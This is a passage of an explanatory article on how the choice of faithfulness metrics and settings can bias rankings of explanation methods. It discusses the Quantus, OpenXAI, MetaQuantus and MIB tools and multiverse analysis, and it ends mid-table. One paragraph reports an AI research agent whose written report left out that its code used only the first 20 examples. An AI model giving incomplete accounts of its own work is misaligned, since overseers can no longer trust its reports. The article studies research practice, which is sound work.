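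Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 samples, drawing all the data from the same normal distribution, usually with 20 observations per group, so any apparent effect was due to chance. They then allowed some freedom in the analysis and counted how many samples produced at least one significant result.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to test, or their average | 9.5% |
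| Whether to add 10 observations per group after a first test | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| All of these together | 60.7% |

The 9.5 per cent is lower than the 14.3 per cent (1 − 0.95³) that three independent tests would give. The two outcomes had a correlation of 0.5 and the average contains both, so the three tests often succeed or fail together. The same explanation applies to the middle rows of the table for the six metrics.

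Simmons and colleagues also ran an experiment to show how far this freedom can go. They had 20 students listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, and asked for their birth dates and their fathers' ages. After adjusting for the father's age, they found that the students who had heard the Beatles were nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference. The data were real and the statistics were legitimate, yet they supported the impossible conclusion that listening to a song makes people younger.

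The same reasoning applies to faithfulness scores, but the numbers do not carry over. A researcher who uses a significance test commits to an error rate, so a rise from 5 to 61 per cent breaks that commitment. Ranking explanation methods involves no such commitment. Some method always comes first, and the 25 per cent figure assumes that the methods are equally good, which nobody can check without ground truth.

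The variation also has a different source. The simulated researcher exploits chance differences within one sample, whereas an author who switches from noise to blurring exploits a lasting difference between two tests. LRP's first place on MNIST under blurring would probably hold on a thousand new digits. The simulated effect is always zero, but a method that wins on sufficiency and loses on comprehensiveness may have a real strength, and the author's error is omitting the unfavourable result.

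### How selection gets into a paper

The most direct way to produce a favourable report is to choose the metric after seeing the results. This can be hard to distinguish from a reasoned preference. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduces an attribution method, states that deletion is better suited than insertion to evaluating explanations. It also reports that its own method performs best on the deletion benchmark, while a rival, RISE, does very well on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because most of the score comes from the first few patches, which the two tests treat differently. Readers can weigh that reason alongside both sets of results. Without the insertion results, the same preference would have looked like a neutral choice of metric.

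Authors can also tune their own method's settings. In the same paper, a finer grid improved the method's deletion score from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion score from 0.402 to 0.340, so the best grid depends on which metric the author plans to report. Tuning is legitimate, but the comparison is unfair if rival methods run with only one setting. Suppose that an author tries n settings, that three rivals get one each, and that all the scores are independent draws from the same distribution. The author's method then gets the highest score with probability n / (n + 3), which is 77 per cent for ten settings, even on a single metric fixed in advance. Klein and colleagues avoided part of this problem in LATEC by tuning the explanation methods by eye, without using the scores.

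*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), which explains models with structured outputs such as the direction of a person's gaze, discloses such a choice. For each network, it selected the option with the larger deletion score after the fact, on the same 767 validation images. Readers can therefore discount the score a little, which they would not know to do without the disclosure.

Leaving out unfavourable metrics makes a method look better even when a paper still reports several. In the earlier example of four equal methods and six independent metrics, each method has an expected average rank of 2.5. If the author drops the two metrics on which the favoured method did worst, its expected average rank on the remaining four improves to just under 2.0, while its rivals' worsens to about 2.7. The table still looks thorough because it contains four metrics. Results can also be missing for legitimate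 reasons. *Attribution Through the Decoder* omits one set of KernelSHAP results because they predate a correction to the metric, and it discloses this.

Wickstrøm and colleagues observe that researchers usually choose settings by their own judgement and often draw on earlier studies. Precedent is a good reason to choose a setting if the author adopts it before seeing any scores. But when earlier studies all differ, as the seven circuit studies did, an author can find a citation for several settings and use whichever gives the most favourable result. An author can also copy a setting that was itself selected this way. If an earlier author chose large pixel groups because they suited a method with broad heat maps, a later author who copies that choice for a similar method gets the same advantage without searching for it.

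Finally, a metric may resemble the method it evaluates. The occlusion example showed how this can guarantee that the method wins, and the resemblance is common because methods and metrics often start from the same idea. Hsia and colleagues note that many explanation algorithms find important features by observing how the output changes on different subsets of the input, which is also how comprehensiveness and sufficiency work. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) makes the same point about Shapley values and concludes that methods and metrics share their limitations. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), some metrics mainly compute their own similarity to the explanation method, and the developers of the M4 benchmark acknowledged that this may skew results for LIME. An author who believes that a feature is important if removing it lowers the output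 is likely to build both the method and its test on that belief, so this bias can arise before the author has seen any results.

### How often it happens

None of this shows that authors actually select among variants. In psychology, a simulation by Simmons and colleagues showed only how easily false positives could arise, but many later articles cited it as if it had shown a high rate of false positives in the published literature, as Replication Index's *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022), a researcher's blog post, points out. Evidence of what researchers do came from other sources, such as a survey that Simmons and colleagues cite, in which about 70 per cent of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data after looking at interim results.

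The available counts for interpretability cover what papers report. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed papers from twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, 33 per cent offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that look right, and 58 per cent measured something. Of those that measured something, 73 papers, or about 40 per cent, measured exactly one property of the explanations, often their agreement with human expectations rather than their faithfulness to the model.

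Those figures describe an earlier period. The reviewers read the main text of each paper but not the appendices, where authors often put extra metrics. They also counted properties rather than metrics, so a paper with four deletion metrics would count as testing one property. Most importantly, an author who reports one metric may have run only one.

Anecdotal evidence is also subject to selection, because the author picks the examples. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn in their review, *Unifying VXAI*, that evaluations based on such evidence risk cherry-picking favourable cases.

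*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7 per cent of explainable AI papers give evidence from a human evaluation, whereas the conference review found user studies in 22 per cent of its papers. The rate is unlikely to have fallen that far in a few years. The two figures are not comparable because the newer audit covered a much broader literature and used keywords to find candidate papers.

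Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on the internal mechanisms of models. Five used a metric such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim requires, and three more partly did so. In such a paper, choosing a convenient metric could make the causal claim look much better supported. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, had one person code them, and did not estimate how common the practice is in the field. Their follow-up found no dedicated section on assumptions in any of 30 papers, but the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section might not show.

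*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct check for favourable selection. It describes an AI system that reads a project's report, inspects its code and reruns its experiments. The system was applied to 30 interpretability projects, 20 by an AI research agent and ten by people. One of the agent's reports gave a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, without disclosing that the code had used only the first 20 examples. The full dataset gave 0.72, so this choice lowered the score and wasn't favourable selection. In a repository written by people, the code for some reported experiments was missing. This prevents anyone from checking those results, but it is the reverse of running a metric and not reporting it.

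Bai and colleagues designed one of their checks partly to catch undisclosed switches from a planned method to a more favourable one. The check compares the plan with the code, which works for an AI agent that writes its plan down first. The human projects often had no plan on file, so Bai and colleagues reconstructed one from the finished paper, which means the plan can't include any metric that the paper leaves out.

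A limited search found no study comparing the metrics interpretability researchers ran with the ones they published, and no survey of researchers about this. Contradictory rankings in the literature don't show that researchers select favourable variants, because honest researchers using different defensible settings would produce them too. The sensitivity studies show that selecting among variants would often produce a more favourable report, but how often researchers do so is unknown.

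### Whether a reader can detect it

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied a closely related problem. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's decision. In their invented example, Bob's model refuses Alice a loan. Bob tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the second explanation.

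Their definition follows this example. A provider has a set of models, a set of explanation methods and a utility function, which ranks the explanations that the models and methods can produce. An explanation is cherry-picked if it isn't ranked first. The difficulty is that an auditor sees only the utility function that the provider discloses. In another of their loan examples, the applicant is a woman aged 30 with a temporary job and an income of €25,000:

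| What would have to change | Features changed | Distance after rescaling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income to €28,000, gender to male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income to €26,000, job to permanent, age to 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

A provider who chooses between the two explanations by counting changed features has to reveal the role of gender. But a provider can also look at both explanations first, declare a preference for the shortest distance, and give the explanation that doesn't reveal it, while appearing consistent. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance". Researchers do the same thing when they choose a faithfulness metric after seeing which one favours their method.

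They consider three levels of access:

- **Full procedural access.** The auditor has the stated models, methods, utility function, code and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).
- **Partial procedural access.** Something is missing, such as the seeds or the model itself.
- **Explanation-only access.** The auditor has only the explanations that the provider gave out.

The experiments used the Adult dataset, a standard set of personal records, with a random forest as the model and DiCE to generate counterfactuals. DiCE ran with ten seeds, which gave ten candidate explanations per person. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, relationship or marital status. When the provider claimed to minimise distance, an auditor with full access caught this within ten people, because some reported explanations were further away than necessary. When the provider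 instead claimed to minimise the number of changed features, the auditor found nothing in the first ten people, because many candidates tied. The first 100 people included eight detectable cases. An auditor who checked ten of those 100 at random would miss all eight about 42 per cent of the time.

Cherry-picking was even harder to detect without the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run over 500 people. In each pair, one run was barred from changing the sensitive features and the other was unrestricted. The restricted run changed fewer features in 25 pairs, and so looked better. This can happen because DiCE tries random changes and stops at the first that works, so a smaller search space sometimes leads it to a simpler answer. Variation between seeds often exceeded the effect of the cherry-picking, which made the cherry-picked explanations statistically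 indistinguishable from ordinary ones.

An auditor who sees only the explanations can hardly ever prove anything, because almost any explanation could have come from some model and method. An exception is when the provider names a simple kind of model and the explanations imply behaviour that such a model can't have.

The finding about full access applies directly to faithfulness papers. Public code lets a reader reproduce the published table, but doing so doesn't show which other tables the author produced. The finding about seeds probably applies less well, because it comes from one dataset, one type of model and a program that searches at random. A deletion score averaged over 1,000 images should vary much less between runs, so a change of metric can move a ranking by far more than the noise does. Even a large move doesn't show that the author chose the metric for its result, because another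 author could have picked the same metric for good reasons.

The definition fits only cases in which the provider had a real preference and departed from it. An author who had no metric in mind until the heat maps were finished had no earlier preference to depart from, so no amount of access would reveal a discrepancy.

Readers of a methods paper have an advantage over Alice because the common metrics are public, and anyone with the model, the data and the explanation code can compute the ones the paper omits. If the method ranks first on deletion but last on insertion, the reader knows that the general claim is fragile. The published code may not show whether the author saw that result and left it out or never ran the test.

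## Shared toolkits and benchmarks

Without shared software, authors have to program each metric from its published description, and so do readers who want to compute metrics that a paper leaves out. A toolkit is a code library that already implements the metrics. All its users can run the same code with the same default settings, and computing another metric takes a line of code and some computing time. A benchmark also fixes the models, the data and often some of the settings, so that its organisers can rank methods on a public leaderboard.

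### Quantus

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, presented a Python library for evaluating explanations, which they had first described in a 2022 preprint. Three older libraries that they compared it with had one or two evaluation metrics each. Quantus had 27, in six categories:

| Category | What the metrics check | Metrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | Whether important features affect the output more | 9 |
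| Localisation | Whether the importance falls inside a marked region | 6 |
| Robustness | Whether the explanation survives small changes to the input | 4 |
| Complexity | Whether a few features carry the explanation | 3 |
| Axiomatic | Whether the explanation has certain formal properties | 3 |
| Randomisation | Whether the explanation deteriorates when the model or its labels become random | 2 |

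The text of the same paper mentions more than 30 metrics and describes the list as steadily expanding, so any printed count soon goes out of date. Users can display the current list with one command.

The user supplies a model, some inputs with their labels, and the explanations, then picks a metric and its settings. The paper's sample code for pixel flipping uses a black baseline and absolute importance values. Both choices can change a ranking, as the earlier examples of black MNIST backgrounds and strongly negative pixels showed. An author who copies the sample code adopts both without considering either.

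Quantus' *User guidelines* list three settings that usually influence results significantly: how the metric alters the input, whether and how it normalises the importance values, and whether it keeps their signs. The guidelines recommend adding a random explanation as a control to check that a metric behaves sensibly on the data, and they state that no single metric is a sufficient criterion. The software also prints a warning about the settings whenever someone sets up a metric, although Quantus' *Getting Started* page explains how to switch the warnings off.

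The Quantus developers also warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified the implementations and that differences are likely. Most of the original papers came without source code, some lacked the formula, and others left out the settings, so the developers had to interpret the descriptions. "Faithfulness correlation" in Quantus may therefore differ from the metric in the paper that proposed it. Two papers that use the same version of Quantus with the same settings are still comparable with each other, which separate implementations would not guarantee. However, a mistake in the shared code affects every paper that relies on it.

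### OpenXAI

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) standardizes much more of the evaluation. It uses tabular data instead of images, with five real datasets on credit, income and criminal justice and one synthetic dataset. Each dataset comes with two trained models, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The benchmark also includes six attribution methods and a random control.

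The first version of the paper reports twenty-two metrics and the latest reports eleven, but they differ only in how they count. Both include eight metrics for faithfulness and three for stability. The first version also counted eleven fairness metrics, each of which computes one of these metrics separately for a majority and a minority group, such as men and women, and compares the two averages. A method that explains the model equally badly for both groups would do well on the fairness metrics. In the published results, the gradient multiplied by the input had the smallest gap between groups, although Agarwal and colleagues note that it underperformed on faithfulness and stability.

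Six of the eight faithfulness metrics compare an explanation with a known correct one, for instance by counting how many top features the two share or checking whether their signs match. The other two, PGI and PGU, need no ground truth.

A model trained on synthetic data may not use the features that determine the labels. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them. A model could use C and D and still be accurate, and an explanation that correctly named C and D would count as wrong. To prevent this, OpenXAI's generator draws well-separated clusters of points whose features are independent within each cluster. For each cluster, it randomly picks which features count and how much, and computes the labels from those features alone. Agarwal and colleagues offer a proof that any accurate model trained on such data must rely on the chosen features.

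Their main tables use real data, however, and take the coefficients of the logistic regression as the ground truth. The coefficients are a natural choice because they fully describe the model. These are some of the results for HELOC, a dataset of 9,871 credit records with 23 features:

| Method | Rank correlation with the coefficients | Sign agreement | PGU (low is better) | PGI (high is better) |
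| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.005 | 0.251 | 0.123 | 0.130 |
| Plain gradient | 1.0 | 0.469 | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.0 | 0.469 | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.0 | 0.274 | 0.054 | 0.177 |
| Gradient × input | 0.390 | 0.255 | 0.123 | 0.135 |
| SHAP | 0.384 | 0.269 | 0.121 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.994 | 0.929 | 0.156 | 0.104 |

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is the most faithful method overall, with an average advantage of 30.7 per cent on PGU across datasets. They also write that LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each input, is considerably more faithful than the other methods on HELOC. LIME is worse than random on both PGU and PGI in this table, so they may be referring to the results for the neural network.

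The perfect rank correlations are weak evidence about the methods, because in a logistic regression the gradient always ranks features by the size of their coefficients. The model computes the probability σ(w·x + b), and its gradient for feature i is the coefficient wᵢ times a positive factor that is the same for every feature. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives wᵢxᵢ instead, up to the same factor. This is 0.2 for a feature with a coefficient of 2 and a value of 0.1, and 1.5 for one with a coefficient of 0.5 and a value of 3. Changing the first feature would affect the score more than changing the second by the same amount, but the second contributed more to this applicant's score. Both rankings correctly describe a fully known model, but the benchmark counts only the ranking by coefficient as correct.

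A small implementation detail can greatly change the score of Integrated Gradients. The method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, and its usual definition then multiplies that average by the difference between the input and the baseline. In a logistic regression with a baseline of zero, this would give the same ranking as gradient × input, and so a correlation of 0.390. OpenXAI's version scores 1.0, so it almost certainly omits the multiplication. Many papers would call either version Integrated Gradients.

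The plain gradient and SmoothGrad should get the same scores in the PGU and PGI columns, because both rank the features in the same order as the coefficients, and these metrics use an explanation only to select the top k features. Yet SmoothGrad's PGU is less than half that of the plain gradient, which does slightly worse than random. The standard errors are too small to explain the difference.

The most likely cause is how the metrics handle signs. The plain gradient gets only about half the signs right but has a perfect rank correlation, so the correlation must ignore signs. If the code for PGU and PGI keeps them, it would treat a large negative value as unimportant, and two methods with identical rankings by size could score very differently. SmoothGrad's overall lead would then be due largely to the signs it happens to produce. Whether to keep signs is one of the three settings that Quantus'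 developers warn about, and this benchmark seems to have used both options in the same table.

The stability results have a similar problem. The metrics divide the size of the change in the explanation by the size of the change in the input or in the model's response, so they cannot be negative. Several printed values are negative, which suggests that they are logarithms. If they are logarithms, lower values are better, but the tables treat the values closest to zero as best. On the German Credit dataset, this makes SHAP the most stable method for changes to the input, at −0.230. On a logarithmic scale, SmoothGrad would be the most stable, at −4.780, and SHAP would beat only the random control.

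OpenXAI has one leaderboard per dataset. Researchers who want to add a method submit their code and results, and the organisers check both before publishing them. Visitors can sort the entries by any metric. In a published snapshot for German Credit, Integrated Gradients ties for first among four methods on two of the ground-truth metrics and comes last on both PGU and PGI. The benchmark fixes the data, the models and the code, but an author who quotes it can still choose which metric to report.

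### Testing the metrics themselves

If a toolkit offers nine faithfulness metrics, users need a way to tell the good ones from the bad. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) introduced MetaQuantus for this purpose in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*. They accept that, without ground truth, nobody can check whether a metric measures faithfulness correctly, so they check whether it behaves reliably.

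MetaQuantus tests a metric by perturbing either the input image or the model's weights. A good metric's scores should barely change under a minor perturbation, which is too weak to change the predicted class, and should change a lot under a disruptive one that changes the class. For each kind of perturbation, MetaQuantus uses a statistical test to compare the scores before and after, and also checks how the scores rank. The final score is the average of the four results, each between 0 and 1.

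On ImageNet, Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics, two from each of five categories. Pixel flipping ranked first with 0.698 and faithfulness correlation last with 0.480, although both are meant to measure faithfulness. These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score of a metric that returns random numbers. For such a metric, the statistical test would give an average p-value of 0.5 under either perturbation, each of the three explanation methods would keep its rank a third of the time, and half of the scores would fall after a disruptive perturbation.

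| What MetaQuantus measures | Random numbers | Faithfulness correlation | Pixel flipping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minor: scores stay similar | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Minor: methods keep their ranks | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| Disruptive: scores change | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Disruptive: scores get worse | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Average | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

With the settings used here, faithfulness correlation scores were barely distinguishable from random numbers. A change to the image too small to affect the prediction changed the ranking of the three methods. An author could have obtained almost any ranking by running this metric a few times with tiny variations.

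Hedström and colleagues point out that none of the ten metrics reached the ideal score of 1, but even an excellent metric would average no more than about 0.875. This is because a metric whose scores shifted only by small random errors would still have an average p-value of about 0.5 in the first row.

Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that the test has limits. A reliable metric may not be valid, since it could give perfectly consistent results while mainly measuring how unusual a damaged image is to the network. The experiments also cover only image classifiers. Across four datasets, the robustness and randomisation categories scored highest, and the researchers suggest this is because those metrics already perturb the input or the model in their own calculations. A metric can therefore score well because it resembles MetaQuantus, just as an explanation method can score well because it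 resembles the metric used to evaluate it.

MetaQuantus is nonetheless useful to an author who has to pick a metric, because its scores depended very little on which explanation methods the researchers included. The author can use these scores to justify the choice independently of their own method. But the metric also has to test the claim the author is making. Pixel flipping and faithfulness correlation test different claims, and an author who wants to show that importance numbers predict changes in the output cannot do so with pixel flipping, however reliable it is.

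### AutoCircuit and MIB

For circuits, the closest equivalent to Quantus is AutoCircuit, which Miller and colleagues released with their study of the "John and Mary" circuit. It can replace the signal along individual connections with zeros, means or values from another prompt, and includes several algorithms for finding circuits. Its main practical advantage is speed. Testing every connection in a model one by one is slow, but Miller and colleagues report that their code does it significantly faster than the earlier implementations they tried. This makes it feasible to repeat an evaluation under many settings, though the user still has to choose them.

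*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, takes most of them away. Its circuit track covers four tasks, including the "John and Mary" task, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, on models from GPT-2 to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For the evaluation it fixes:

- the altered prompt that goes with each original prompt, and so the replacement values;
- the output metric, which is the logit difference;
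- the zero point, which is the score of the model with everything ablated;
- ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them;
- a rule for comparing sizes, under which a whole component counts as all its outgoing connections.

Entrants decide how to search for the circuit. They can practise on public data, but the official score comes from a private test set. For the "John and Mary" task, this set contains names and objects that do not appear in the public data.

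The benchmark keeps two metrics because its designers found that researchers used "faithfulness" for two different goals. One is to find the components that help the model do the task. The other is to find every component that affects the result, including harmful ones. If f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the connections, the two metrics are

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, with k from 0 to 1

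A higher CPR is better, and a CMD of 0 is ideal. As long as no circuit outperforms the full model, CMD is 1 − CPR, and both metrics give the same ranking. They diverge when a circuit leaves out harmful components. If one method's circuits all scored 1.3 and another's all scored 1.0, the first method would have the better CPR, but the second would have the better CMD (0 versus 0.3). Authors still have to choose between the metrics, but the choice now corresponds to a stated goal.

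Averaging over ten sizes also stops authors from picking the size at which their circuit looks best, but it gives little weight to small circuits. Because k runs evenly from 0 to 1, circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the area, and circuits with less than a tenth account for only about a tenth. Suppose one method reproduces the model perfectly from 1 per cent of the connections upwards and another only from 5 per cent, and both recover nothing below that. Their CMD scores would be about 0.01 and 0.03. Researchers usually want the smallest circuit that works, so most would consider a fivefold difference in size important, but it barely changes the score. A logarithmic scale for k would have made the difference prominent and been just as easy to defend.

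MIB also compared several ways of searching for circuits. Exact patching replaces each connection in turn and measures the effect. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, which takes much less computation, and two refinements average the gradients over several steps. MIB scored the results on GPT-2 and on a small model that its designers trained to contain a known circuit for the "John and Mary" task. For the small model, the score is the chance that a connection inside the known circuit ranks above one outside it.

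| Search method | Replacement values during the search | CMD on GPT-2 (low is better) | Score on the known circuit (high is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | none | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | altered prompt | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching | mean | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching | optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.77 |
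| Refined, averaged over inputs | altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| Refined, averaged over activations | altered prompt | 0.03 | 0.81 |

On GPT-2, searching with altered prompts works far better than searching with means or optimal constants. The designers say they expected this because the evaluation also uses altered prompts. On the known circuit the advantage disappears, and means and optimal constants do slightly better. Exact patching has the best CMD on GPT-2 but the worst score on the known circuit, well below chance. The known circuit is a single small model, and random rankings scored only 0.44 there instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The designers also ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. But its fall from best to worst is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a method can rank high on the leaderboard without finding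 the right connections.

A 2025 competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most effective entries for circuits combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Both strategies reduce noise, so some of the differences in performance between earlier methods may have come from the instability of single runs.

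### Cheap reporting and cheap searching

Toolkits are a flawed remedy for selective reporting because they also make it easier to search for a favourable result. Quantus treats every combination of settings as a separate metric, and one function runs them all on every explanation method. Nine faithfulness metrics with three baselines and optional normalisation would give up to 54 results per method. Even without varying the settings, using nine independent metrics instead of six would raise the chance that a given method out of four equally good ones ranks first on at least one metric from 82 to about 92 per cent. Toolkits also remove a practical reason to stop after two metrics, since an author no longer has to spend days programming an extra one.

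Hedström and Höhne, who helped develop Quantus, evidently recognise the danger, since they wrote the study of manipulation with Wickstrøm. But the toolkit saves everyone the same work, so a reviewer can ask for the other eight metrics knowing that they take an afternoon, and a sceptical reader can run them without asking. Whether this outweighs the easier search for a favourable result depends on how often anyone does either. Authors always see their results before publication, while a check requires someone else to have the time, the model and a reason for suspicion. A toolkit is therefore most useful where the full set of results is already required by a journal or by a convention such as the Mean Resilience Rank, which averages a method's rank over all the settings.

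A second complaint is that defaults standardise an evaluation without justifying it. Nobody has shown that a black baseline is right, and if thousands of papers use it because it was in the example, their agreement is not evidence that it is. This is true, but it is a different problem from selection. A default that someone else chose years earlier cannot depend on how the new method scored, so it protects against selection even if it is arbitrary. It does not protect against an error that all the papers share. OpenXAI's apparent inconsistency about signs would favour the same methods every time, and repeating the evaluation with the same code would only confirm the result. Defaults also give no protection against selection if authors feel free to depart from them. Quantus' developers say that settings may and should change with the task and the data, which is sensible advice but also lets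 authors search for settings that favour their method.

Benchmarks close that gap by making the settings compulsory, but this gives the designers the freedom that authors used to have. MIB's designers chose the altered prompts and the even scale for circuit size, and the method they found best on average is one that Hanna, a member of the team, had proposed earlier with other researchers. Such overlap is common because people who build benchmarks have usually built methods too. Nothing suggests that the team biased the rules. They published them, kept two metrics where one would have been simpler, and explained which searches the evaluation favours. For methods that did not exist in 2025, their choices are as independent as a toolkit's defaults. The remaining risk comes from the entrants. The private test set prevents them from memorising names, but the formula for CMD is public, so a team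 can adjust its method until it scores well. Klein and colleagues found that occlusion benefits from its resemblance to one of the region-removal metrics. On a leaderboard, methods can come to resemble a metric simply because people imitate the top entries.

Testing explanations against a known correct answer seems to leave less room for dispute, but such answers are available only in special cases. The features in OpenXAI's synthetic data are independent, unlike income, education and occupation in a real credit file. Quantus' developers point out that a model may use only one of two closely correlated features and, after retraining, may use the other. The correct explanation then changes although the data do not, so an answer derived from the data alone would be wrong for at least one of the two models.

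Known cases can help rule methods out, even if passing them proves little, but only after someone checks that the method measures the same thing as the known answer. If a method can't find a circuit that someone deliberately put into a small model, there is no reason to trust it to find one in GPT-2. Exact patching on MIB's known circuit appears to be such a failure. Gradient × input also scored badly on the logistic regressions, but it gave a correct answer to a different question from the one being tested. Neither toolkits nor leaderboards check for this mismatch automatically.

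## Reporting every defensible variant

A benchmark's designers settle the evaluation choices for everyone who uses it. An author can instead run the evaluation under every defensible combination of choices and publish all the results. This prevents the author from reporting only the favourable variants, although someone still has to decide which combinations are defensible.

### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

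Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, proposed reporting every defensible variant in psychology. Before analysing raw data, researchers exclude some participants, transform some variables and sort people into categories. Each combination of these decisions produces a different data set, which can give a different result. Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis (and a Few Other Things)*, start from a single analysis in which the link between fertility and religiosity differed between single women and women in relationships (p = 0.012). Steegen and colleagues also ran the alternatives and concluded that analysing one data set can mislead.

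For a faithfulness score, the model, the inputs and the explanations stay the same, and the procedure has five steps:

1. List every choice in the evaluation and the options for each.
2. Remove combinations that are indefensible or redundant, before seeing any scores. Zero is not a defensible baseline for MNIST digits, for example, and standardising the importance values before drawing a deletion curve is redundant.
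3. Run everything that remains.
4. Show the whole distribution of results.
5. Find out which choice causes the spread, by holding one choice fixed at a time and measuring how much disagreement is left.

The best-known form of the fourth step is the specification curve (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020). This chart has two panels. The upper panel shows the results of all the variants in order of size, and marks in the lower panel show which options produced each result.

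Suppose an author compares methods A and B using three baselines and three group sizes, which makes nine variants. A wins all six variants that use noise and loses all three that use blurring. The upper panel would show these wins and losses, and the lower panel would show that every loss used blurring. A reader learns that group size doesn't affect which method wins here, and that the comparison depends on whether blurring is a fair way to remove a pixel.

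### The Mean Resilience Rank

Wickstrøm and colleagues proposed a way to reduce such a set of results to one number per method. For each setting a in the defensible set A*, they rank the M methods from 0 for the lowest score to M − 1 for the highest, then average:

MRR = (1 / |A*|) × Σ R(a) / M, summed over every a in A*

R(a) is the method's rank under setting a. For a deletion curve, low values are good. Their MNIST scores with noise and with blurring make a small example:

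| Method | Rank with uniform noise | Rank with blurring | MRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 0 | 1 | (0 + 1) / (2 × 3) = 0.17 |
| LRP | 2 | 0 | (2 + 0) / (2 × 3) = 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 2 | (1 + 2) / (2 × 3) = 0.50 |

Wickstrøm and colleagues applied the formula to all 18 settings on each dataset and published these averages:

| Dataset | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
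| MNIST | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| All | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.01 |

Saliency ranks worst on every dataset, although it had the best score on three of the four in the usual setting. Wickstrøm and colleagues conclude that LRP and KernelSHAP rank consistently higher. However, the averages are unreliable, so they don't show that the usual setting hid a weakness in Saliency.

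With three methods, the ranks in any setting are 0, 1 and 2, so the three averages must sum to 1. On PneumoniaMNIST they sum to 0.91. If the other two values are right, LRP's should be about 0.30, which would not change the overall order. The spreads are a bigger problem. The table gives LRP's average on FashionMNIST as 0.33 ± 0.00, which means it came second in every setting. Yet in the search that favoured Saliency on the same dataset, LRP came last, with 43.80 against 31.83 and 37.36.

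A common programming error would explain this. Many sorting routines return the methods in order of score instead of each method's rank. If the code numbered LRP 0, Saliency 1 and KernelSHAP 2, the row labelled "LRP" would contain the number of whichever method came first. A value of 0.33 with no spread would then mean that Saliency came first on FashionMNIST in every setting, as it does in all the comparative scores published for that dataset. On MNIST, the value of 0.22 ± 0.15 would mean that Saliency came first in two thirds of the settings and LRP in one third. That fits the scores, since Saliency came first with uniform noise and LRP with blurring. The error would also explain why Saliency's scores on ImageNet conflict with its average rank.

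If this is what happened, Saliency won most often on at least two of the datasets, and the published conclusion is nearly the opposite of the truth. The printed numbers aren't enough to prove it, but Wickstrøm and colleagues released their code, so someone could check.

This problem doesn't invalidate the approach, but the approach has other weaknesses. It needs a lot of computation and an expert to define the set, as Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge, and each method's score depends on which others it is compared with. Suppose A beats B in two of three settings, so A has the better average rank. Now add two weak methods, C and D, which rank below both in those two settings but between B and A in the third. A's ranks become 0, 0 and 3, and B's become 1, 1 and 0. B now has the better average, although neither A nor B has changed. An author could therefore influence the result by choosing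 which rivals to include. Ranks also ignore the size of a difference, so a lead of 0.4 points on PneumoniaMNIST counts as much as a lead of five.

### Explanation Multiplicity

Mahale's multiverse analysis of circuits, the largest so far, starts from European Union law, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work. If a provider includes a circuit in that documentation, a second competent analyst with the same model and tool should be able to reach a compatible account.

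Mahale used GPT-2 small and the "John and Mary" task, and varied seven choices:

| Choice | Options |
| --- | --- |
| Search objective | 7 |
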